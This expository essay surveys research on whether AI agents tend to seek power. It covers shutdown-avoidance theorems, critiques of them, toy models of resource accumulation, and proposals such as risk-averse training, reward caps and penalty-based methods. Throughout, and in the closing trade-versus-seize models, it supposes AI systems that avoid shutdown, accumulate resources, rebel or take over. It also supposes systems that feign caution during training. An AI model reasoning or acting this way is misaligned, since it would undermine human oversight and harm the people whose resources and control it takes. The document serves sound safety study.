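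Suppose the shopper is clumsy and gets its favourite good 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the bicycle is its favourite, it takes the money 30% of the time; otherwise, it takes the money 90% of the time. Money is therefore still the more likely choice for three quarters of reward functions. A shopper that picks a good at random also takes the money three quarters of the time, because money leads to three of the four goods. But a shopper that always takes the bicycle, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable, so the argument does not apply to it.

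In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered the effect of training. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal that fits the rewards it received, and then put it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, because training can leave many possible goals that match in every situation the agent has met but differ in the new one. For example, if training has shown only that the shopper prefers boats to pianos, the chance that the bicycle is its favourite is still one in four.

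Turner has become wary of how people use the early results. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a LessWrong post that presents them. He stood by the narrow technical claims but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because its account of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning is so unrealistic. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but a trained system may have a different goal. Turner recommended the work on retargetability as more realistic on this point. To predict a trained system's behaviour from that work, one still has to show that training could have steered the system to the various outcomes, and about how often.

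### Which kinds of power an unknown agent wants

Tarsney's model does not use discounted rewards. His agents make a finite series of choices and care only about the final outcome. He judges a position's power by the set of lotteries it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. The agent then maximises its expected utility and breaks ties at random.

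Tarsney then compares four ways in which one position can give more power than another.

| Notion of power | The stronger position | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Offers every lottery that the weaker one does, and more | Is more likely to choose it than not |
| Interiority | Extends beyond the weaker one's lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Meets the inclusion test after some relabelling of outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
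| Permuted interiority | Meets the interiority test after some relabelling | Is more likely to choose it than not |

If the money in the shop could also buy the bicycle, the money would give more power by inclusion, because its options would include the bicycle. No agent would be worse off taking the money. Three quarters of agents would strictly prefer it, and the rest would be indifferent and toss a coin, so a random agent would take it with probability 7/8. In the original shop, the money cannot buy the bicycle, so inclusion holds only after relabelling.

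Relabelling outcomes weakens the guarantee because an extra lottery may not change which branch any agent chooses. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is a copy of the upper lottery with A and B exchanged, and the second is extra. Because C has the same probability in all three lotteries, an agent that prefers A to B goes up and an agent that prefers B to A goes down. An agent with random preferences is therefore equally likely to go either way.

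Survival fits the inclusion test fairly well, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore. Tarsney considers the case for resources weaker, because the claim that money or energy helps with every possible end is somewhat idealised. He also grants that most real choices rule something out, so inclusion and interiority will seldom hold exactly.

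The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney admits that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks they are still informative about the risks agents will take to gain power. Every agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get a position that is more powerful by interiority, while only some agents will do so for one that is more powerful merely by inclusion.

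### Power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney's tests leave many pairs of positions unranked. He proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely. In a raffle for the four goods, for example, the first power lets an agent veto one good, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it buy extra tickets for one good, giving that good a chance of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

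| Agent's tastes | Value of the veto | Value of the extra tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Three goods worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One good worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent uniform rewards, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is satisfied by most outcomes wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is satisfied by few wants a better chance at the one good outcome. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, an agent is equally likely to prefer either option, and the two options have the same average value. Predicting which kind of power an agent will seek requires some knowledge of its preferences, but the argument was meant for cases where those preferences are unknown.

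This problem fades as an agent gets close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Someone who can name the winning good needs neither a veto nor extra tickets. No position serves any goal better than absolute power, and because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a real chance of getting it will be tempted unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require a very large sacrifice. The argument implies much less about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it may mean giving up a quiet private life.

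### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent would tend to do if its desires were random. According to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Gallow finds that instrumental reasoning favours only a few things: preserving options, preserving the agent's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. It does not favour taking control of other people's affairs. Gallow also argues that a bias towards keeping options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible. Disempowering humans might remove options, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. In the shop, preferring the money to the bicycle gives the agent no reason to rob the till if the robbery would make the shop close.

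A defender of Bostrom could answer that preserving options already involves a good deal of resource seeking. When getting money or energy closes off no options, it passes Tarsney's inclusion test, and an agent that favours options will favour it. Developers also don't choose their systems' desires at random. They tend to want systems that carry out large tasks, and money and computing power help with those more reliably than with an arbitrary wish. This is a fair reply about resources, but it assumes something about the agent's goals instead of treating them as unknown, and the same developers will also try to give their systems goals that make harming people unattractive.

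### How much power

Thorstad distinguishes seeking some power from seeking control over humanity, and argues that the theorems don't establish enough to support a forecast of catastrophe. Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. That may explain why an agent already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try. Extrapolating beyond their theorems, they conjecture that very patient agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

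The shop example shows that agents can favour more options without having an unlimited appetite for them. Suppose an agent has enough money to choose among three goods and can add a fourth to the list. If adding it doesn't reduce reward, no agent loses and a quarter of them gain. If it reduces reward by c per step, only a fraction (1 − c)⁴/4 of agents want it, which is about 16% when c is 0.1. Before subtracting c, the average gain is 1/20 from a fourth good and about 0.0001 from a hundredth. These agents nearly always accept more options when doing so doesn't reduce their reward, but they soon stop giving up reward for them. An agent whose goal is always helped by more material, such as a paperclip maximiser, could keep making that trade for much longer.

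Tarsney replies to part of this by arguing that precise odds hardly matter for worries about catastrophe, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming. He would most like to know how often such an agent would seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing. Calculating this would require a defensible distribution of goals and an estimate of those losses, and he has neither. He also considers agents that object to seizing power as such, like a person who won't rob a bank. He suggests that if one knows nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. In that case, it would not be certain that an agent will seek power, but agents might still do so more often than not.

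One agent can have more power without others having less. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each would give way if anyone else asked for different toppings. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks POWER would disempower others.

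### Counting states and counting goals

In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and nothing happens there except harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. If agents really would go in, the danger has an easy fix. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

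The shop example can be changed in the same way. If the bicycle comes in a hundred colours, each with its own random reward, the bicycle branch becomes optimal for 100 out of 103 reward functions. For agents that don't care about colour, it is still optimal for only one in four. The theorem is correct in both cases, but before counting states one has to decide which differences between them could matter to the agent. For shutdown, a sensible basis for deciding is the tasks people would give a machine. Most of these, such as fetching coffee or running a warehouse, concern the world outside the machine, and it can hardly do them while shut down. The argument that such a machine has a reason to keep running therefore still holds, but it now depends on what people want machines for and much less on the number of states.

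Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging their rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit a crime. In an earlier paper, he similarly objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. Designers choose rewards with some care, and in the regional resource model they could give a large weight to the region where people live.

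Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that some members of an orbit may be far more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How much a designer's care helps depends on which comparisons the training covers. In the shop, knowing that the agent prefers the bicycle to the boat raises the chance that the bicycle is its favourite from 1/4 to 1/2. If the agent also prefers the bicycle to the piano, the chance rises to 3/4, so most of the remaining reward functions favour the bicycle. Training can therefore reverse the bias if it tests the right choices, but the bias stays the same if it tests none of them. Thorstad is right that we can't tell from the theorems which of these to expect for an advanced system, but his confidence in designers also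 needs evidence.

### Clever agents with simple goals

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are wise enough to overpower humanity yet don't understand why they shouldn't. He considers simple reinforcement learning a poor model of sophisticated thought. A system trained by reward may develop rich internal representations that its training objective does not describe, and language models already reproduce many human moral judgements.

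The objection weakens some uses of the theorems more than the theorems themselves. A Markov decision process describes the agent's choices and rewards, and finding an optimal policy in it can be arbitrarily hard. The reward function can also include moral values, and an agent with strong enough moral values would not take power where doing so harmed people. The theorems don't establish how often training would produce such values. Understanding alone doesn't settle that question, because an agent can know that people disapprove of an action without giving their disapproval any weight.

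Thorstad agrees that one could argue for such a gap between understanding and motivation, but insists that somebody has to make the argument. As evidence for his own view, he told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but refusing a monstrous plan that someone spells out is easier than noticing the harm in a small step towards completing a long task.

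## When accumulation pays and what makes an agent stop

Unlike the money in the shop example, many resources can grow. An agent that owns a factory can use it to make paperclips or to build a second factory, but it makes no paperclips while it builds. How long it should keep building depends on how fast its resources grow, how much time it has, how strongly it prefers paperclips now to paperclips later, and exactly what its objective rewards. Designers have therefore looked for objectives that give an agent less reason to build.

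### Using capital or growing it

A small model illustrates the trade-off. An agent owns an amount of capital k, which it can use, reinvest, or split between the two. Using all of it produces output at a rate of k per year. Reinvesting all of it makes the capital grow at rate g but produces no output. The agent wants as much total output as possible by date T and places no value on capital left over at the end. The model and all the arithmetic based on it are made up for illustration and come from no published source.

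Suppose s years remain. An agent that uses one unit of capital to produce for a short time dt gets dt units of output. If it reinvests that unit's output instead, it gains g·dt of extra capital, which can produce g·dt·s units of output before the end. Reinvesting is better when gs > 1, that is, when more than 1/g years remain. With a lot of time left, the agent can also reinvest what the extra capital produces, which adds to the advantage. So the best plan is to reinvest everything until time T − 1/g and then only produce. If T is 1/g or less, the agent should produce from the start.

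When T is at least 1/g, this plan yields a total of

(k₀/g) × e^(gT − 1),

where k₀ is the starting capital. With g at 0.1 a year and T at 50 years, the agent accumulates for 40 years, by which time its capital has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 54.6. It then produces for 10 years and makes about 546 times its starting capital. Had it produced from the start, it would have made 50 times its starting capital.

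| Years available | Years of accumulation | Output under the best plan | Output without accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 546 | 50 |
| 100 | 90 | 81,031 | 100 |

What the agent makes does not affect when it switches. If a unit of capital made three staples a year instead of one paperclip, both sides of the comparison would triple and the switch would come on the same day. For the first 40 years, an observer could not tell the staple maker from the paperclip maker. This is a very strong form of convergence, but it holds only for goals that the same capital can serve and for which more output is always better.

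### Impatience and the risk of shutdown

Now let the agent discount the future at a rate r, so that output t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its full value. This corresponds to a yearly discount factor γ of e^(−r). A unit of capital that the agent uses for the remaining s years is now worth (1 − e^(−rs))/r instead of s. Reinvesting pays as long as g times this value is greater than 1, so the agent switches to production when the time remaining is

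s* = −ln(1 − r/g)/r.

As r approaches zero, s* falls back to 1/g. With g at 0.1, the agent starts producing 13.9 years before the end at a discount rate of 5%, and 25.6 years before the end at 9%, instead of 10 years without discounting. As r approaches g, s* grows without limit. Once r reaches g, accumulation is never worthwhile, however far away the final date is, because the value of future output falls at least as fast as the capital grows. For an agent with 50 years, accumulation stops being worthwhile at a slightly lower rate, about 9.93%.

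If there is no final date and r is below g, no best plan exists. An agent that accumulates for S years and then produces forever gets a discounted total of k₀e^((g − r)S)/r, which keeps rising with S, so another year of accumulation always improves the plan. An agent that compared starting now with waiting another year would always wait and never make a paperclip. Growth cannot go on like this in any real environment, but the example shows that patience alone does not make an agent productive.

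A risk of shutdown has the same effect on the plan as impatience. An agent that doesn't discount at all but faces a 10% yearly risk of permanent shutdown, compounding continuously, should produce from the start. Over 50 years, its expected output is about 10 units per unit of capital. If it could remove the risk, it could produce 546. The threat of shutdown therefore stops the agent from accumulating but gives it a very strong reason to remove the threat. An agent that also discounts at 10% a year would gain much less, because removing the same risk would only double the value of its output.

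### Many destinations, one road

Economists noticed long before the AI debate that planners with different aims can follow the same path most of the way. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, trace the observation to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928 and John von Neumann's in 1938. According to *Ergodicity and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2025), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name "turnpike" in 1958. A turnpike is an American toll road. On a long trip, it is worth detouring to reach the fast road and staying on it until close to the destination, wherever that is.

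To see why a turnpike exists, suppose growth has diminishing returns. In another made-up model, k machines make √k units of output a year. The agent can count each unit as paperclips or install it as a new machine, but it can't turn machines back into paperclips. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, so production after replacements is √k − k/10. This is highest at 25 machines, which make 5 units a year, 2.5 of which replace worn-out machines.

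Over the whole period, the agent's paperclips equal its total net production minus the increase in its stock of machines. If the starting and final stocks are fixed, so is that increase, and the agent should maximize total net production. That means getting to 25 machines as fast as it can, staying there, and leaving only when it has to.

Suppose an agent starts with one machine and has 100 years. It reinvests everything for about 11.8 years to reach 25 machines. If it must finish with 64 machines, it stays at 25 for about 70 years and then builds for the last 18.3. If its goal doesn't depend on how many machines are left, it stays at 25 for about 74 years and stops replacing machines 13.9 years before the end. The agent does the same thing under either goal for more than 80 years.

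*Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021) gives a worked example in which an agent spends money over horizons of 5 to 19 steps. The best plans keep its wealth near 2.23 for most of that time and spend everything by the end. In *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014), the best path also stays almost stationary for a long stretch in the middle.

Von Neumann's version has no such ceiling. Several goods produce one another with constant returns, so doubling all inputs doubles all outputs. The turnpike here is the mix of goods that grows fastest, and the economy keeps growing as long as it stays on it. A planner who wants to end with as much steel as possible and one who wants to end with as much grain as possible both stay close to that mix until late in the plan.

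The theorems need several conditions, which vary from one version to another:

- The horizon must be long compared with the time it takes to get onto the turnpike and off it again. An agent that must start and finish with 64 machines needs 9.4 years to let the stock fall to 25 and 18.3 to rebuild it, so with less than about 28 years it never gets there. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) illustrates a case where the start and the end are so close together that the best path goes straight from one to the other.
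- The agent must be able to reach the turnpike from its starting point, and its final target from the turnpike.
- Time away from the turnpike must cost something. In von Neumann's version, every other mix must grow more slowly. Control theorists use a condition called strict dissipativity, which says roughly that, once one has credited the agent for changes in its stock, every moment away from the steady state involves a loss. In the machine example, that loss is the shortfall in net production below 2.5.
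- If the agent discounts the future, the rate usually has to be low. With heavy discounting, the best path in a model with several goods may cycle instead of settling down.

These theorems support part of the case for convergent instrumental goals by showing that optimal agents with different ends can pursue the same means for most of their existence. They don't show that the agents will pursue ever more of them. The agent in the machine example has an objective that sets no limit on paperclips, yet it stops at 25 machines because a 26th would require more output for replacements than it added. With a discount rate of 10%, it would stop at 6.25. Whether accumulation continues depends here on returns and upkeep, which an agent's objective cannot change.

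### Asking for less

A designer who can't rely on the environment to limit accumulation might cap the reward instead. Suppose the agent in the first model has 50 years and one unit of capital, and its reward stops rising at 50 units of output. It can reach the cap by producing from the start, or by accumulating for any length of time up to about 49 years and then producing. All of these plans earn the same reward, so the cap removes the agent's reason to accumulate but doesn't give it a reason not to.

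Uncertainty gives the capped agent a reason to accumulate. Suppose an inspector will reject a random share of the output, with any share from none to all equally likely, and the agent gets its reward only if at least 50 good units remain. If it makes Q units, its probability of success is 1 − 50/Q. Producing from the start gives it no chance, making 100 units gives it a 50% chance, and making 546 gives it about 91%. Because the probability always rises with Q, the agent should make as much as it can, so it accumulates for 40 years, just as the agent without a cap does.

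Bostrom's machine that must make 32 paperclips shows the problem with capping a goal. The cap limits how much success is worth, but not how many resources the agent will use to become more certain of success. A cap works well only if the agent can become certain with few resources, or if using more has some drawback that eventually outweighs a tiny gain in probability.

A satisficing agent accepts a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose. If the agent facing the inspector accepts a 50% chance of success, it can accumulate for about 9 years instead of 40 and then produce.

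But every plan that accumulates for 9 to 49 years also passes the test. The agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers them, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. If one passing plan is to build a powerful maximiser and hand it the task, the agent may choose that. The threshold also matters a great deal. At 90%, the agent has to accumulate for 35 to 44 years, so a demanding satisficer behaves much like a maximiser.

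Telling the agent to take the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources would work in the example. But someone then has to define what counts as a resource, and an agent that minimizes measured use will favour any resource the measure leaves out.

### Diminishing returns

Whether diminishing returns stop an agent from accumulating resources depends on what has the diminishing returns. Giving an agent diminishing returns to resources seems natural because people often lose interest in money as they get richer.

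Suppose the agent in the first model values the logarithm of its total output, so that each doubling of the total is worth the same. A larger total still has a larger logarithm, so the agent ranks all totals in the same order as before, with 546 above 50, and still accumulates for 40 years. Diminishing returns in the total don't change the agent's choice if outcomes are certain and accumulation doesn't require it to give up anything it cares about.

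The best plan changes if the agent values each year's output with diminishing returns. Suppose it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its rates of output over the 50 years. A year with no output would make that sum negative infinity, so the agent can't put production off. When s years remain, it should use a share 1/(gs) of its capital for production, capped at all of it. It uses a fifth at the start, more each year, and everything from year 40. By then its capital has grown about 11-fold instead of 55-fold, and its total output over the 50 years is about 216 instead of 546.

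A preference for steady output slows accumulation considerably, but the agent still reinvests most of its capital at first, because capital reinvested now can make more paperclips next year than it could make today.

### Forty dollars for certain

Diminishing returns do more when accumulation is a gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AI systems to prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent would take it. Forethought's target agent has the utility function

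u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is its wealth in dollars and α, its degree of risk aversion, is 0.01. The certain $40 has a utility of 0.330, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.316. As Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, calculate, this agent would be indifferent between the gamble and about $38 for certain. It isn't timid, and it would turn down a certain $5 for the same gamble.

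Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it already is. A more human form of risk aversion would let it take bigger risks as it got richer. The utility also never rises above 1, so if the chance of winning is low enough, no prize can make up for it.

Forethought wants to use this to make deals with systems whose goals are wrong. Suppose such an agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it control of the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to promise it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. If it has the utility function above and thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised, an offer of about $394 is enough. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, that is about 10 cents a day. An agent with an α of one millionth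 would need about $3.94 million, which might still be a low price for a very capable worker.

In general, if the agent gives rebellion a probability p of success and payment a probability q, it cooperates when

q(1 − e^(−αx)) > p,

where x is the payment. No payment can satisfy this if p is at least as large as q. The scheme therefore fails for an agent that is nearly certain it would win, or one that doesn't trust people to pay. Forethought accepts this and aims at earlier, weaker systems, which it hopes to pay for help in aligning the later ones.

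More risk aversion isn't always better either. Forethought describes an agent that can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal for a 99% chance of $10. The agent cooperates when its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but steals when α is above about 0.07, because it then cares almost entirely about getting something rather than how much it gets.

Suppose the first model also includes a 2% yearly risk, compounding continuously, that someone notices the agent accumulating and shuts it down before it has made anything. The agent has 50 years and decides how long to accumulate before it starts to produce. A risk-neutral agent accumulates for 37.5 years. With the utility function above applied to units of output, an agent with α at 0.01 accumulates for about 19 years, and one with α at 0.1 produces from the start. Without the 2% risk, all three accumulate for 40 years. Risk aversion therefore discourages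 getting resources only when doing so is dangerous. Forethought acknowledges that its agents would still prefer more to less, and argues that the desire for resources may be so hard to train away that it is better to shape it.

Risk aversion can also favour taking control when more control means less risk. An agent that cares about paperclips might worry that small events today will have large, unpredictable effects on how many paperclips exist in the long run. Taking over would reduce that uncertainty. Forethought concludes that a slightly larger payment would outweigh this benefit. It is less sure about agents that care only about human welfare, which might disobey an instruction, or do something much worse, to avoid a tiny risk of a terrible future. It therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare.

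### Whether training can produce it

Nobody can offer an AI system a real chance to take over the world during training, so a system that learned caution from small gambles would have to apply it to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical choices in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low and then asked it about astronomically large ones. Before training, it picked the safe option about 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to around 70%, and the weakest method raised it to 39%. The caution carried over, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider it reliable yet. A takeover needs to happen only once, so a model that turns down the safe option in about 30% of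 cases is a poor safeguard.

Dhoot and colleagues tried a different kind of training on two Qwen models and two from Google's Gemma family. They gave one copy of each model a description of a character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". A second copy learned to answer as the first would, without seeing the description. The training never included menus of gambles with numerical probabilities, yet the trained models did about as well on such menus as models that had practised on them. The best versions of the Qwen models also kept their caution much better when the choice came in an unfamiliar form. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would take a gamble just good enough to accept.

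The models' stated inclination to seek wealth changed little, which fits Forethought's aim of changing the attitude to risk without removing the desire for resources. But all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues treat as an unintended change that needs more study. In the growth model, this would further reduce accumulation, since an impatient agent switches to production earlier. It would also make a system worse at any legitimate task that requires patience. These results come from answers to written questions, which may not match what the models would do with real resources.

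Ordinary development, by contrast, seems to be making many models less risk-averse. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens on average, and the later GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. They attribute the change to newer models calculating the expected value, often without regard to what is at stake. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception and more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

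This result makes Forethought's proposal more relevant, because a model that is risk-neutral about resources would be expensive to pay. But the result is weak evidence about takeovers, because the test used only even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

Forethought also has to explain why an agent that wants paperclips would become cautious about money. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and knows that each extra dollar buys the same number, should be risk-neutral about money too. Training it out of risk neutrality must therefore change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought expects the goal to change, since an agent with false beliefs or poor reasoning would do badly in the rest of its training. It acknowledges that a system that already has large ambitions and understands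 that it is in training could instead give the cautious answers until the stakes were high enough for it to stop.

### A penalty on changes in ability

Caps and risk aversion change how the agent values its results. Another approach keeps the task's reward but penalizes the agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls this attainable utility preservation. He worried about mistakes in the reward function. If such a mistake leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment, correcting the reward won't repair it. A robot that keeps its ability to pursue many other goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one.

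The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In its standard form, the method replaces the reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the division makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could already achieve. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. The agent therefore incurs a large penalty both for spilling paint on the factory floor, which hinders many goals, and for seizing a second factory, which helps with many. If the auxiliary goals are random, the penalty resembles one for changing the agent's POWER.

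Turner reports that random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour in small gridworlds. The method also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules, and it didn't make the agent worse at its task there. He doesn't claim to have found a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

The growth model illustrates how the penalty works and how it might fail. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to make other products with the same capital the agent uses to make paperclips. Each year of reinvestment raises the agent's capital, and therefore what it could achieve on those goals, by about a tenth, so the penalty for that year is about 0.1λ. Making paperclips leaves the capital unchanged and incurs no penalty. Forty years of accumulation therefore incur a total penalty of 4λ and yield 496 more paperclips than producing from the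 start. With λ at 1, the penalty hardly matters. The agent gives up accumulation only when λ is above about 129, and just below that value it still accumulates for about 37 years.

An agent with ten times the capital would need a λ ten times as high, because its paperclips increase with its capital and the proportional penalty doesn't. To set λ, the designer has to know roughly how much the agent stands to gain. A λ that is too high can stop the agent from doing anything useful that also changes what it could do later.

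The penalty also depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. Suppose its capital is money in an account that pays 10% interest. The balance now grows when the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for spending money to make paperclips but not for accumulating it. With λ at 100, the agent lets its balance grow for about 41.6 years, longer than it would with no penalty. A designer could instead compare the agent's abilities with those it had at the start, but then the agent would be penalized for changes it did not cause and might try to prevent them.

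## Taking, trading and holding back when others own resources

Nobody else owns anything in the growth model, so the agent can only use its capital or build it up. But most steel, land and electricity in the real world already has an owner, so an agent that wants these things has to buy them, take them or do without. Writers on AI disagree about which of these a capable machine would choose.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares respond to two writers who expect powerful AI systems to cooperate. Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems must become ethical, because cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals. J. Storrs Hall argued that powerful systems would behave well in order to gain from trade. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of Hall's book *Beyond AI*, is more optimistic still. It suggests that people have become better by becoming smarter and that machines will become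 better than people.

In the talk *Ethics for Machines*, Hall recalls that early chess programs lost their queens because they searched too few moves ahead, and concludes that an agent does better the further ahead it plans. Theft could be the same kind of mistake, since a thief gains something now but may lose a trading partner later.

The economic case for cooperation rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

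The AI saves 10 joules by this exchange. But the person spent 10,000 joules on the video, and an AI that took that energy could make 500 videos with it. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than ignoring the other party, but not that it is better than taking what the other party owns.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that an agent trades only where seizing resources would gain it less than trading. They find Waser's view reasonable while the machine is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. They argue that it fails once the machine has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage and can gain far more by rearranging the places where people live, and people can't stop it. Testing this claim requires a different model from theirs.

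### When seizing beats trading

In a made-up example, an agent and its neighbours have 100 units between them. If they trade, the agent ends up with 30. If the agent attacks, the fight destroys 40 units and the winner takes the remaining 60. The agent wins with probability p and gets nothing if it loses.

An attack is worth 60p on average, where p is the chance of winning, and trade is worth 30, so a risk-neutral agent attacks when p is above 1/2. In general, it attacks when p is greater than its payoff from trade divided by the winner's payoff from a fight. This threshold doesn't depend on what the agent wants the units for, as long as each one is worth the same to it. A risk-averse agent needs better odds, about 0.57 with the utility function that Forethought proposed and α at 0.01.

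Now suppose a new stock of 100 arrives every year and the agent has a discount factor of 0.9. If the neighbours go back to trading after every attack, the agent faces the same choice each year and the threshold stays at 1/2. If they instead refuse to trade for one year after an attack, the agent loses this year's trade and next year's, so attacking is better only if 60p > 30 + 0.9 × 30, or p > 0.95. If they refuse for two years, the agent shouldn't attack even when it is certain to win.

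This works because the agent needs its neighbours to get next year's 30 units. Suppose instead that the winner captures the source of the stock, such as a mine that it can run alone. If the damage is permanent, the winner gets 60 units every year, compared with 30 from trade, and the threshold returns to 1/2 however patient the agent is. If the winner can repair the damage within a year, it gets 60 units in the first year and 100 every year after, and the threshold falls to about 0.31.

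| What follows an attack | The agent attacks if p is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the parties meet only once | 0.50 |
| Trade resumes the next year | 0.50 |
| The neighbours refuse to trade for one year | 0.95 |
| The neighbours refuse to trade for two years | Never attacks |
| The winner runs the source alone, with permanent damage | 0.50 |
| The winner runs the source alone and repairs it within a year | 0.31 |
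| In a single meeting, the neighbours destroy 20 of the 60 units the agent wins | 0.75 |
| In a single meeting, a court returns what the agent took one time in four | 0.67 |

A longer planning horizon therefore makes the agent more peaceful when it depends on its neighbours and more aggressive when it can replace them. Hall is right that looking further ahead benefits the agent, but it may harm neighbours the agent can replace.

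Enforceable contracts change the value of both attacking and trading. A court that takes back stolen goods makes attacking less valuable, and if it recovers them half the time, the agent has no reason to attack. A court can also make trade more valuable. If the neighbours fail to deliver a third of the time, trade is worth only 20 units and the threshold drops to 1/3. Holding the neighbours to their promises brings it back to 1/2. Both effects require a court that the agent can't overpower. An agent strong enough to defeat its neighbours and the court together faces the same choice as in a single meeting without a court.

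The example also treats the agent's 30 units as fixed, although a stronger agent can demand more. With an 80% chance of winning, the agent expects 48 units from a fight and its neighbours expect 12. Since fighting would destroy 40 units, any division that gives the agent between 48 and 88 is better for both sides than fighting. The neighbours therefore have reason to offer one, and the agent could get most of the stock without attacking anyone. Even if Waser and Hall are right that a powerful machine would prefer a deal to a fight, people could still lose most of what they have.

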